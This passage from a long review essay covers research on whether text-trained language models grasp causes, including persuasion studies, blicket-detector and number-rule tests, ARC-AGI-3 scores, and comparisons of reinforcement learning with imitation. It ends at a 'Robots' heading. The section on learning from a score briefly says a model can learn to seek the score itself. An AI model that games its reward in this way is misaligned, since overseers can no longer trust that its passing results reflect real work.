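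Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, found that GPT-3.5 gave almost identical answers on every run to some questions about politics and moral philosophy. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found simulated societies more uniform than human ones, as well as more cooperative. For a pollster, this uniformity can be worse than a biased average, because even a correct average doesn't distinguish a town split evenly between supporters and opponents of a planned bypass from a town that doesn't care.

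Researchers have tried to recover the missing variety by simulating particular people with models known as *digital twins*. Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford built agents from long interviews. The Decoder reports that these agents predicted their subjects' answers to a national social survey with 85% accuracy, far better than agents given only demographic details. The 85% is relative to how well people matched their own answers two weeks later, so if someone repeats 80% of their answers, their twin gets about 68% right. The twins also matched the human results in four of five experiments. However, Gupta (2026) later reported in the *Science News* article *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that digital twins don't yet replicate the views of the individuals they model.

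Accuracy also varies between groups. Bickley notes that GPT-4 did somewhat better for white and Republican samples in the *Nature* study, and that combining its predictions with human forecasts worked better than either alone. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* similarly concludes that simulation can sometimes approximate people but is too unreliable to replace them.

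### Training on what people did

If text lacks records of actual choices, adding them to the training data should help, and it does. Liu and colleagues mention that an earlier team fine-tuned a language model on the same collection of gambles, and that the model then predicted people's choices about as well as specialised machine-learning models do. The model could therefore learn how people gamble from enough examples of their choices.

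In *Nature*, Binz and colleagues (2025) introduced Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than psychologists' existing models did, and it also did well on some kinds of experiment that weren't in its training data. The team claimed that it could predict behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) notes that this claim has drawn pointed criticism, and that researchers disagree about what the model is predicting.

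Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, used 2.9 million responses from about 400,000 participants in 210 experiments. On studies absent from training, their best model's predictions were 36% closer to the distribution of people's responses than those of the model they started from. Because the training data contained every participant's answer, the model could learn how much people's answers vary as well as the average answer.

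Centaur was also trained on text, in which its designers described each experiment and recorded the button each person pressed. Text can evidently include this information, but ordinary writing lacks it because people outside laboratories don't record 10 million button presses. The improvement still applies mainly to what people do in experiments. Pressing a button for a few dollars is an action, but it is very different from choosing a pension or leaving a marriage.

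### Persuading people

One argument that models do understand people is that they are good at influencing them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with a human or an AI, and rate it again. The AI systems were frontier chat models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the topics and prepared for about eight hours. The table gives the shift in agreement compared with a chat about something unrelated.

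| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. In a separate experiment with real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising donations for Save the Children.

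The AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost immediately. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. They had also instructed it to persuade by giving information, the strategy that earlier experiments had identified as the most effective, so it didn't need to work out for itself what changes people's minds. Matching world-class debaters at their own pace still takes considerable skill at predicting how a person will respond to a written argument, and text contains many examples of such responses.

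Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* that changing what people say is different from changing what they do. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI models tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions, which required entering a name and email address on a separate website. Compared with a neutral conversation, persuasion raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

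The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most did not gain the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. Giving information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. Letting the model mix all the strategies gained the most signatures, at 23.7 points. Attitudes changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it.

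Participants also rated how much they had learned from the conversation. In the first experiment, these ratings correlated at 0.87 with the change in attitudes and −0.15 with the effect on signing. A persuader who relied on people's own accounts of a good conversation would have chosen the strategy that was least effective at getting them to act.

In a conversation, unlike in a forecast, a model also sees each reply and can change its approach, so it could persuade someone whose behaviour it couldn't have predicted. To test whether a model knows which approach makes people act, researchers could have it rank the eight strategies by expected signatures before the experiment, then compare the ranking with the results. The strategies differed by only 7.5 points, so the experiment would have to be large to show whether an accurate ranking came from knowledge or luck.

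## Can a model trained on text discover causes by running its own experiments?

A chatbot runs a small experiment when it tries one argument, reads the reply and then tries another. So does a software agent when it changes a line of code to see whether an error goes away. The model's weights stay the same during the session, so whatever it finds out exists only in the session's text, which it rereads before each step.

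Experiments could give a model information missing from its training text, just as a small trial could have settled whether the drug in the patient files worked. To benefit, the model has to know which experiments to run and what to conclude from the results. It may be able to learn this from text, even if the text contains nothing about the system being investigated.

### Learning to experiment from an expert's records

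An apprentice electrician has read logbooks from hundreds of buildings like the earlier one with ten relays and ten lamps. In each building, an expert turned on the main switch, forced each relay off in turn, wrote down which lamps went dark, and then used these notes to turn off one particular lamp. The apprentice starts work in a building that no logbook covers, but she can work out its wiring by repeating the routine there.

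Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, made this argument formally. A system has variables X₀ to Xₙ, and the training records show an expert who first sets each variable and then pursues a goal:

do(X₀ = x₀), …, do(Xₙ = xₙ), followed by the best actions for the goal.

The argument has three steps:

1. The experiments come in the same order in every record, so a learner can copy them without knowing anything about the new system.
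2. Once the learner has run them, it has the results it needs to infer how this system works.
3. Choosing the best action from those results is an ordinary prediction problem, and the learner can see all the information the expert saw.

This doesn't contradict the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, because the learner gets its data about interventions by intervening. Copying the expert also avoids the problem with the doctor's notes, because this expert bases its choices on experimental results, which the records include. Setting one variable at a time is enough only if each cause has a separate effect. If two causes work only in combination, the expert also has to set variables in pairs.

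Lampinen and colleagues tested the argument on small networks trained only to imitate an expert. Each episode had five variables, A to E, with new causal links between them. The network had five steps to experiment, then had to make one variable as large as possible. In the training records, D never influenced E, even indirectly. In the test, D was on the strongest causal route to E, and the network could succeed only by detecting this in its own experiments. It scored close to the maximum. Its choices also matched the expert's better than they matched those of simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value or following correlations.

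A second version had ten variables, and a cue marked the five that mattered in each episode. The network learned to test each marked variable once and ignore the rest, even for sets of variables that never occurred together in training. A follow-up confirmed that the network had to intervene during the test, and that observing the variables was not enough.

### What explanations add

Lampinen and colleagues also built a harder task in which objects differ in colour, shape and texture. The player earns a reward for picking up the object that is unique in one of these features, but isn't told which feature. For the first few rounds the player has a magic wand that can change an object. The player might turn one object into the only square, pick it up, and see whether a reward follows. In the last round there is no wand, and each object is unique in a different feature.

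During training, the environment supplied sentences saying, for example, that the feature was shape and that this object was the only square. The networks learned to predict both these sentences and the expert's actions. Networks trained without the sentences learned the task less readily.

The sentences had a stronger effect when the records were ambiguous. In one experiment, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so the rewards fitted all three explanations. The networks were then tested with objects that were each unique in a different feature. Those trained to predict explanations about shape chose by shape, and those trained on explanations about texture chose by texture. Since the rewards were the same, the explanations determined which feature the networks learned to use. A wrong explanation would presumably have had the same effect, which matters for a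 model that learns from people, who can misunderstand their own actions, such as how they steer a bicycle.

Finally, the researchers gave a text version of the task to Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights and no training beyond pretraining. The prompt contained four worked examples in which the feature that counted was always one of the same two, and in the test it was the third. Chinchilla could apply the strategy to the new feature, but only if the examples included explanations and reasoning. The researchers also helped it by selecting the examples that worked best on the two familiar features and by having it choose its actions from a list.

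This is some of the clearest evidence that training a model to imitate text can be enough for it to learn to run simple experiments. But the systems were small and had no feedback loops, and the networks learned from near-perfect experts. Lampinen and colleagues expect models that also practise to develop more robust strategies. They point out that ordinary text contains many records of experimenting that a model could learn from, such as scientific articles and accounts of fixing a program.

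### The blicket detector

In 2000, Gopnik and the psychologist David Sobel introduced a test of causal learning for children. A machine switches on when objects called *blickets* are placed on it, and the child has to work out which objects are blickets. Under the *disjunctive* rule, any one blicket is enough, while under the *conjunctive* rule, all the blickets have to be on the machine together.

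*Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022) cites earlier research which found that children infer both rules equally well if they get enough evidence. Adults tend to assume that any one blicket is enough. Early language models could infer neither rule. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) reports that LaMDA, a Google chat model, was largely unable to keep track of the evidence, and suggests that this kind of learning may require exploring the world, not just learning from language.

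GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, turned the test into a text game. A model typed commands to put objects on the machine or take them off, saw whether the machine switched on, and then answered questions about which objects were blickets. The models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, reliably worked out disjunctive rules but struggled with conjunctive ones. This gap held across model families, sizes and prompting methods, and performance fell as the game became more complex.

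Conjunctive rules are harder partly because of the tests players choose. Suppose a player knows that two of four objects, A to D, are blickets, but not which two or which rule applies. There are six pairs and two rules, so 12 possibilities. If the player tests A alone, the machine switches on in three of them, so nine remain if it stays off. Testing A and B together is better because the machine switches on in six of the 12, so either result halves the list. Under the conjunctive rule, the machine never switches on for a single object. Testing three objects one at a time therefore rules out the disjunctive rule but leaves all six pairs possible.

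GX-Chen and colleagues found that the models' conclusions resembled those of adults, not children. They suggest that models may have absorbed adults' preference for disjunctive rules from text. The resemblance fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, since a learner could also prefer these rules because they are easier to confirm.

The researchers also found a remedy that didn't require changing the models' weights. They had each model list many possible explanations, removed the duplicates, treated the rest as equally likely, and told the model to choose tests that would eliminate as many as possible. In a game with eight objects, and with enough explanations, models did as well on conjunctive rules as on disjunctive ones. The models could already represent the right answer, but they rarely considered it unless told to list alternatives.

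### Running a test, watching one and proposing one

Earlier studies of adults had shown them a fixed series of tests. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, asked whether adults would do better if they could choose the tests themselves. They called the objects "nexioms" so that nobody could rely on knowing about blickets, and recruited 306 adults, who saw four objects each. They divided them into three groups of 102:

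- *Active explorers* tested any combination they liked and stopped when they were ready.
- *Passive observers* were each paired with an explorer and watched that person's tests and results.
- *Passive proposers* were also paired with an explorer. They thought of their own tests, but the results they received came from their partner's tests.

Half of each group had a machine with a conjunctive rule. In that half, 69% of the explorers identified exactly the right objects, compared with 45% of the observers and 12% of the proposers. Someone picking at random from the 16 possible sets would be right about 6% of the time. With the disjunctive rule, all three groups generally did better, and the explorers were still ahead.

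Explorers and observers saw the same evidence, so the difference between them comes from having chosen the tests. A person who chooses a test has a question in mind that the result answers, while an observer sees the result without knowing the question. The proposers' score is harder to interpret because they didn't see the results of their own tests and were also shown results from someone else's, which could easily confuse people. The experiment therefore shows that planning tests is little use without seeing their results, but it doesn't show how much planning helps by itself.

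Samiei and colleagues then let six language models play as active explorers, with 24 trials for each rule. The table shows the number of trials in which a player got both the rule and the objects right.

| | Conjunctive rule | Disjunctive rule |
|---|---|---|
| People (active explorers) | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
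| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

GPT-5 did better than the average person on both rules, and on the conjunctive rule it needed about as many tests to succeed (10.4, against 11.2 for people). The researchers emphasise that it scored below the best people, but they defined the best people as those with perfect scores. The 24 trials covered only six different puzzles, each played four times. All the models chose their own tests, so the study can't show whether choosing helps a model as it helps a person.

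A newer result suggests that the gap between the two rules can disappear. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved the standard game every time under either rule. But their instructions named the two possible rules at the start, while GX-Chen and colleagues told their models only that there was a hidden rule. If models struggle mainly to think of the conjunctive rule, naming it removes most of the difficulty.

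Alderete and colleagues then changed the rule partway through without telling the model. At first, A and B together switched the machine on. After three successes, only C did. Claude still gave the right answer in 96 of 110 games. In 12 of the 110, it stopped testing after the third success, just before it could have noticed the change. When it tested further, it was right in 79 of 81 games. Most of its mistakes came from deciding to stop experimenting too early.

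### Testing a guess by trying to break it

*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to look for evidence for a belief rather than against it. The psychologist Peter Wason studied it in 1960 by telling people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule. They could propose other sets of three numbers and were told whether each one followed the rule. Someone who guessed "even numbers going up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and 20, 22, 24, and hear "yes" each time. But the rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Trying 1, 2, 3, which doesn't fit the guess, would also have got a "yes" and exposed the mistake.

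Only 6 of Wason's 29 participants got the rule right the first time they announced it. On average, those six had proposed 1.79 sets that did not fit their current guess for every set that did. For the others, the ratio was 0.24.

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, had language models play a similar game with various hidden rules and 45 rounds of guessing and testing. Five models answered directly and six reasoned first, with three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 tested both ways. GPT-4o found the rule in 11% of games and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 73%. Models that more often tried to disprove their own guesses generally found more rules.

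Two instructions that psychologists had developed for people also helped models that reasoned before answering, raising their average success rate from 42% to 56%. One tells the player to pick a property of the last set of numbers and try a set with the opposite property. The other asks the player to look for two rules at once, the hidden rule and the rule for everything that breaks it, so that a "no" is evidence about the second rule. The effects were mixed for models that answered directly.

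Qwen3's largest version found 33% of the rules when answering directly and 41% when reasoning first, but its ratio of tests that contradicted its guesses to tests that confirmed them fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Reasoning apparently helped for a different reason, by improving the guesses and not the tests.

A test that fits the guess can still be useful. If someone guesses "increasing numbers" and the rule is "increasing even numbers", then 1, 2, 3 fits the guess, and the answer "no" proves the guess wrong. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that most of their hidden rules were broad, which makes tests that don't fit the guess more useful than they would be with narrower rules.

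The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3 to imitate the tests that a model had chosen when told to try opposites. Afterwards Qwen3 did better even without the instruction. It also improved on the blicket game, which wasn't in the training, though less than when it was told directly to try opposites. Like the networks that Lampinen and colleagues trained, it had learned by imitation a way of experimenting that it could use on a new kind of problem.

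### Games without instructions

Blickets and number rules are simple puzzles, and a player knows what to look for. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs tests of machine intelligence, made a much more open test. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes its 135 small games, most of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and each has several levels that introduce new mechanics and combine them with earlier ones.

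The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people who were also new to the game. If a good human tester finishes a level in 10 actions and a model takes 100, the model scores (10/100)², or 1%, for that level. A model that tries everything therefore scores almost nothing. The Foundation states that people can solve all of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten testers completed each one.

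When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best models scored almost zero, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.40% and GPT-5.4 at 0.20%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 games played by two slightly newer models, which did no better. The models often noticed what a single action did but didn't work out how to use it. In one game, Opus 4.7 learned that one key turned a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two to copy the target picture.

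The models also mistook new games for ones they knew, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted actions testing rules from those games. Knowledge from training helped the models propose ideas but hurt them when they held on to those ideas. In another game, Opus 4.7 won the first level by accident with a wrong theory of what a click did. It took the win as confirmation, didn't try to disprove the theory, and got stuck on the second level.

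### The need for memory

Some of these failures came from the test's software. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI examined why its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%. The software deleted the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model could see its past moves and some short notes, but not the plans behind the moves. When the record grew too long, the software also dropped the oldest part.

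OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deletions. On the public games, which are easier, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on these games.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra nearly completed the ARC-AGI-3 test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two setups on private games. In the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the other, the software keeps the model's reasoning between steps and summarises long histories. "Effort" is a setting for how much the model reasons.

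| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It described each game as a short set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking changes. When its reasoning was kept, it did about as well at medium effort as at maximum, but without that reasoning it scored more than 35 points lower, even at maximum effort. A model whose weights don't change can store what it learns from an experiment only in text, so it loses that knowledge if the text is removed.

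The scores show that language models can learn how an unfamiliar system works by acting on it. They don't show that text alone made this possible, because OpenAI also trained its reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The games are private, so Astra can't have memorised them, but a developer can still train a model on similar ones. The Foundation believes this happened with its two earlier tests, by accident or on purpose. Gemini 3 used the tests' number code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt never mentioned the code.

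The games are also easier to learn from than most of the world. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, the result appears at once, and there is always a way to win. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), a study of people thinking aloud as they played, found that players could understand many mechanics from changes visible on the screen. Both people and models guessed some mechanics in advance by comparing them with familiar things. The paper suggests giving future games mechanics that contradict such expectations.

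### Noisy results and a limited number of tests

When the machine is reliable, one failure is enough to reject an idea. Alderete and colleagues also built a blicket machine that switched on only 70% of the time when the right objects were on it. A correct combination then fails twice in a row 9% of the time, so the player has to repeat tests and compare how often each combination works. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been perfect with a reliable machine, was right in roughly three-quarters of these games. Software that guided the model through stages of exploring and checking didn't reliably help.

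*Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) tested whether models could work out the causal diagram of an artificial system from noisy data and a fixed number of interventions. Models scored well only if they found most of the real links and proposed few false ones. An established statistical algorithm with a simple rule for choosing interventions scored 42.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 22.9%. Random diagrams scored 23.6%, so GPT-5.4 did no better than chance. The algorithm proposed few links and was usually right about them, while the language models proposed too many.

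Deb and colleagues describe these results as a check on the benchmark, not a judgment of models, partly because random guessing scored so high. GPT-5.4 had also scored only 0.20% on the ARC games, so its result on the benchmark is weak evidence of how GPT-6 Astra would handle noisy data.

The hard part for models seems to be deciding which data to collect. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu and Peng, 2026) tested models on artificial systems whose variables had no meaningful names, with limits on the experiments they could run. Models did much better when they were given well-chosen evidence than when they had to gather it themselves. The paper traced 94.5% of their mistakes to the design of the experiments and the rest to the conclusions drawn from them. Relaxing the limits didn't reliably solve the problem.

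Part of the reason may be that scientific papers, like published plans, seldom mention the options their authors rejected, so a model can read many examples of inference from well-chosen evidence but few of how to choose that evidence. Liu and Peng didn't test this explanation. If it is right, records of scientists choosing between possible experiments should help models choose experiments, as examples of well-chosen tests helped Qwen3 with the blicket game.

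## What does training through action add, and is it necessary?

Reinforcement learning (RL) changes a model's weights, so the model brings what it learned by acting to every later task, not just to the rest of one session. Developers now use RL extensively to train models in mathematics, programming and tool use, but they usually pretrain the models on text first. Several prominent researchers think this is the wrong order, or that text is the wrong material to start from.

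### The case for learning from experience

In his interview with Patel, Sutton argued that a learner has to predict what will happen, see what does happen, and adjust. A chatbot can predict a user's reply when asked, but its network doesn't change if the user replies differently. Sutton also argued that pretraining has no standard for a right answer, because it only supplies what people wrote. An agent with a goal has such a standard, since some of its actions earn a reward and others don't.

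In his view, knowledge consists of claims about the agent's own experience, such as which event follows which action, so the agent can check each claim against what happens next. A robot that tried to ride by following the cyclist's post would discover within a second that the steering advice was wrong.

Sutton points out that nobody shows a baby how to move its eyes, and that squirrels learn all about their world without going to school. He makes an exception for mathematics because a system can compute the consequences of mathematical assumptions but has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world. His view is therefore compatible with language models' success on Olympiad problems, which Patel had raised as an objection.

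BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that Sutton and his colleague Khurram Javed left the research firm Keen Technologies in July 2026 to found Oak Lab. The lab aims to build agents that keep learning from experience while they run. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes their "big world hypothesis", that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's model of it is always an approximation and needs constant updating. Sutton's former student David Silver has gone further with his company, Ineffable Intelligence. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, its investors Huang and Lin summarise the plan as "No pre-training. No imitation."

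Yann LeCun, who spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist, has a different objection to text. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he argues that a four-year-old has learned more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot has learned from all the text online. His company, AMI, is building world models meant to understand the physical world as a child or an animal does.

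A rough calculation shows why the comparison is plausible. A child who is awake for 11 hours a day has been awake for about 16,000 hours by the age of four. The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, or about 60 terabytes at four bytes per token. Spread over 16,000 hours, that is about one megabyte per second, roughly the data rate of high-definition video. But the amount of data is a poor measure of what a learner gains, because an hour spent looking at a bedroom wall provides a lot of data and very little new information.

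LeCun's argument supports training on video more than training through action. A slow-motion video of the cyclist would show the push to the left that she didn't mention in her post, so video can fill many of the gaps in text. But video is still observational data. A video of the patients in the drug example would not reveal a hidden trait that makes some of them both take the drug and recover.

### The case for prediction first

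In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel replied that imitation and RL complement each other. He described predicting the next token as RL with an episode one token long. He conceded that this teaches a model what a person would say, but thought it mattered more whether the model then learns faster from real outcomes. Developers have used RL to train models that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Patel argued that the developers could not have done this without starting from a model of human text.

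Patel's example is the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo started from records of human games, and its successor AlphaZero started without them. Both played better than any person, and AlphaZero was stronger. Patel concluded that human data may not be needed in the end but can still be the practical way to get there. In the interview, Sutton had said that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be harmful, but that in practice researchers get locked into it and methods that learn from experience overtake them.

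Go suits Sutton's argument because a program can play millions of games cheaply and the rules never change. Doctors and engineers can't run trials this way, and when each trial is expensive, it helps to start with few possible explanations. In the drug example, text might narrow the explanations to Model A and Model B, and a small trial could then tell them apart.

The argument that a little interaction is enough therefore depends on the model having learned the right explanation from text. In the blicket game, models rarely considered the conjunctive rule until researchers made them list alternatives. If every writer believed that cyclists steer right to turn right, a text-trained model might never try steering left, whereas an agent that learned by moving the handlebars at random would try it early on.

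A commenter on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* observed that Sutton was thinking of how infants learn, while Patel was thinking of how scientists and engineers learn. An infant can test most of what it needs to know, but an engineer who tried to rediscover metallurgy without books would make little progress.

### Learning from a score

Suppose a programming function returns a sorted copy of a list, but three-quarters of forum posts about it wrongly say that it sorts the original. A model that imitates these posts perfectly makes the same mistake 75% of the time.

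In RL, the model writes programs and another program tests them. GRPO, a common method, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts. If a passing program scores 1 and a failing one scores 0, then two passes in eight attempts give an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives +1.73 for a program that passed and −0.58 for one that failed. Training then makes the model more likely to write programs like those that passed and less likely to write programs like those that failed. This weakens a false belief that makes programs fail, even if most writers share it.

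This correction works only for beliefs that affect the score. If the model also believes the function is fast, but the tests don't measure speed, training won't correct that belief. If the person who wrote the tests makes the same mistake as the model, training reinforces it. A model can also learn to seek the score itself, which raises problems for alignment.

If a model makes eight attempts at a problem and all of them fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. This happens 92% of the time when the model's success rate is 1%, but only 6% of the time when it is 30%. Pretraining therefore matters to RL because it makes success common enough for the model to learn from the scores. Patel also pointed out that a model learns little even from a successful episode, because it may produce tens of thousands of tokens and get back roughly one bit, pass or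 fail.

Acting also takes a learner into situations that imitation never covers. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) explains that an imitator sees only the expert's actions and never what other actions would have led to. An imitator that makes a mistake on 1% of steps has a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without one. A mistake may put it in a situation that no expert was ever in, where the training data has no example of how to recover. An agent that practises sees the results of its own mistakes.

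Training through action may not give a model all the information it needs. If the program that copied the doctor from her notes treated real patients, the results would soon show that its forecast of recoveries was too high. But it still couldn't tell which patients had the symptom, so it would need some way to examine them to match the doctor.

### The same task with both kinds of training

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compared RL with imitation on two tasks whose rules changed after training. In an arithmetic card game, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a task that involved finding the way through real streets from written instructions, training used absolute directions and the test used relative ones. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that in a text-only version of the street task,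 accuracy per step under the changed rule rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with RL and fell from 80.8% to 1.3% with imitation.

A model trained to answer "north" would fail almost every question that requires "left", even if it had learned the route well, so the second model's score of 1.3% probably doesn't mean that it had lost what it learned about streets. The experiment measures how rigidly a model sticks to the form of its examples. The researchers also found that the model needed some imitation training before RL to make the format of its answers stable.

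Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later gave imitation a fairer chance in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They pointed out that the model made eight attempts at each question during RL, while imitation typically trains a model on one solution per question. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on mathematics problems and tested it on 12 tasks outside mathematics. RL raised its average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. They then gave the imitating model more examples.

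| Examples for the imitating model | Number | Result outside mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| One correct solution per question | about 15,000 | Clearly below RL |
| As many correct solutions as RL had produced | about 39,000 | Slightly below RL |
| As many attempts as RL had made, right and wrong | about 138,000 | About equal to RL |

Imitation did better than RL when trained on 138,000 examples, 90% from the RL-trained copy of the same model and 10% from a stronger model. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) had already argued that imitation can match RL if the data are suitable.

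These results weaken the claim that a model has to act for itself to generalise, but they don't show that action is unnecessary, because most of the best examples came from a model that had already learned by acting. Hou and colleagues found that larger sets of examples contained more of the rarer ways to solve a problem, and that these methods helped on other tasks. Even attempts with wrong answers were useful, perhaps because they contained correct steps. Published solutions usually omit both unusual methods and failures. Much of RL's advantage seems to come from the records it generates, which another model can imitate.

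Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, made a similar comparison with causal questions. Each question described a system of ten on–off variables, including every link and probability, and asked for a probability at one of the three levels of Pearl's hierarchy. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion weights, either with RL, where a model reasoned in writing and was rewarded for accurate answers, or with imitation, where it learned to give the correct answer directly.

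For the two larger models, RL gave better results than imitation on association and intervention questions, and also when the models were tested on a different level from the one they were trained on. It made the models less likely to treat an intervention as an observation, as when someone estimates a drug's effect directly from patient records. RL failed with the smallest model, which rarely calculated correctly before RL and often skipped the calculation and guessed afterward. When models were both trained and tested on counterfactual questions, imitation did better than RL at every size.

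Part of RL's advantage came from reasoning. On association and intervention questions, the largest model did better when asked to reason, with no further training, than after it had been trained to answer directly. Since every question stated all the facts, RL taught the models to calculate more reliably but gave them no new knowledge of causes in the world.

### Learning from someone else's actions

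A model can also learn from *interaction logs*, which record an agent's actions and the environment's response to each. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in five text-only environments. They had GPT-4o act in four of them and recorded 40,000 to 70,000 attempts in each, including failures. For the fifth, which simulates calls to software tools, they used 160,000 existing examples. They fine-tuned small models to predict the environment's next response, then compared them with large general models given only three examples in the prompt.

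| Environment | Best general model | Qwen2.5-7B after training on logs |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, household tasks | 77.04% | 99.87% |
| SciWorld, science experiments | 73.08% | 98.60% |
| TextWorld, text adventures | 49.12% | 70.60% |
| WebShop, online shopping | 66.09% | 79.05% |
| StableToolBench, software tools | 0.00% | 48.90% |

The small models never took actions themselves. They learned by predicting text, as in pretraining, but the text came from the environment and recorded what each action did. A good log of another agent's actions was enough for this purpose.

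The general models knew more about households and shops than the table suggests. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the environment's response exactly, and in TextWorld several wordings can describe the same state. GPT-5 scored 35% on the household tasks without examples and 67% with three. Three examples can't have taught it much about kitchens, so they probably taught it the game's wording. The scores of zero for software tools may also be misleading, since a general model can't guess the exact output of a tool it has never seen.

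A more practical test is whether plans that work in the predicted world also work in the real one. Li and colleagues had agents act inside the small model's predictions, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. In the household game, the replayed plans succeeded 96% as often as plans made in the real game. For the online shop, the figure was 67%, mainly because search results vary widely. Li and colleagues conclude that such models need logs that cover a wide range of behaviour.

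Logs work well here partly because GPT-4o chose its actions from what the game displayed, and the small model saw the same display. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2027) examines what happens when a hidden factor influences both the action and the result. In an online shop, for example, staff might mark an order as paid only after the customer phones, and the same call might trigger the shipment. The logs would then show that orders ship after someone marks them as paid. An agent that marked an order as paid without the call would expect a shipment, but the order would not ship.

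Song and Cai proved that even the best predictor based on such logs keeps making errors when an agent acts. In a linear system with one hidden factor, the squared error is at least (γm)², where γ is how strongly the factor affects the result and m is the difference between the factor's average value when others chose the action and its average when the agent chooses it. This bound doesn't depend on the number of logs, so collecting more of them can't remove the error. The error can also spread to later steps that depend on the first prediction. If the agent marked a few randomly chosen orders as paid and watched what happened, it would find the mistake quickly.

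### Robots

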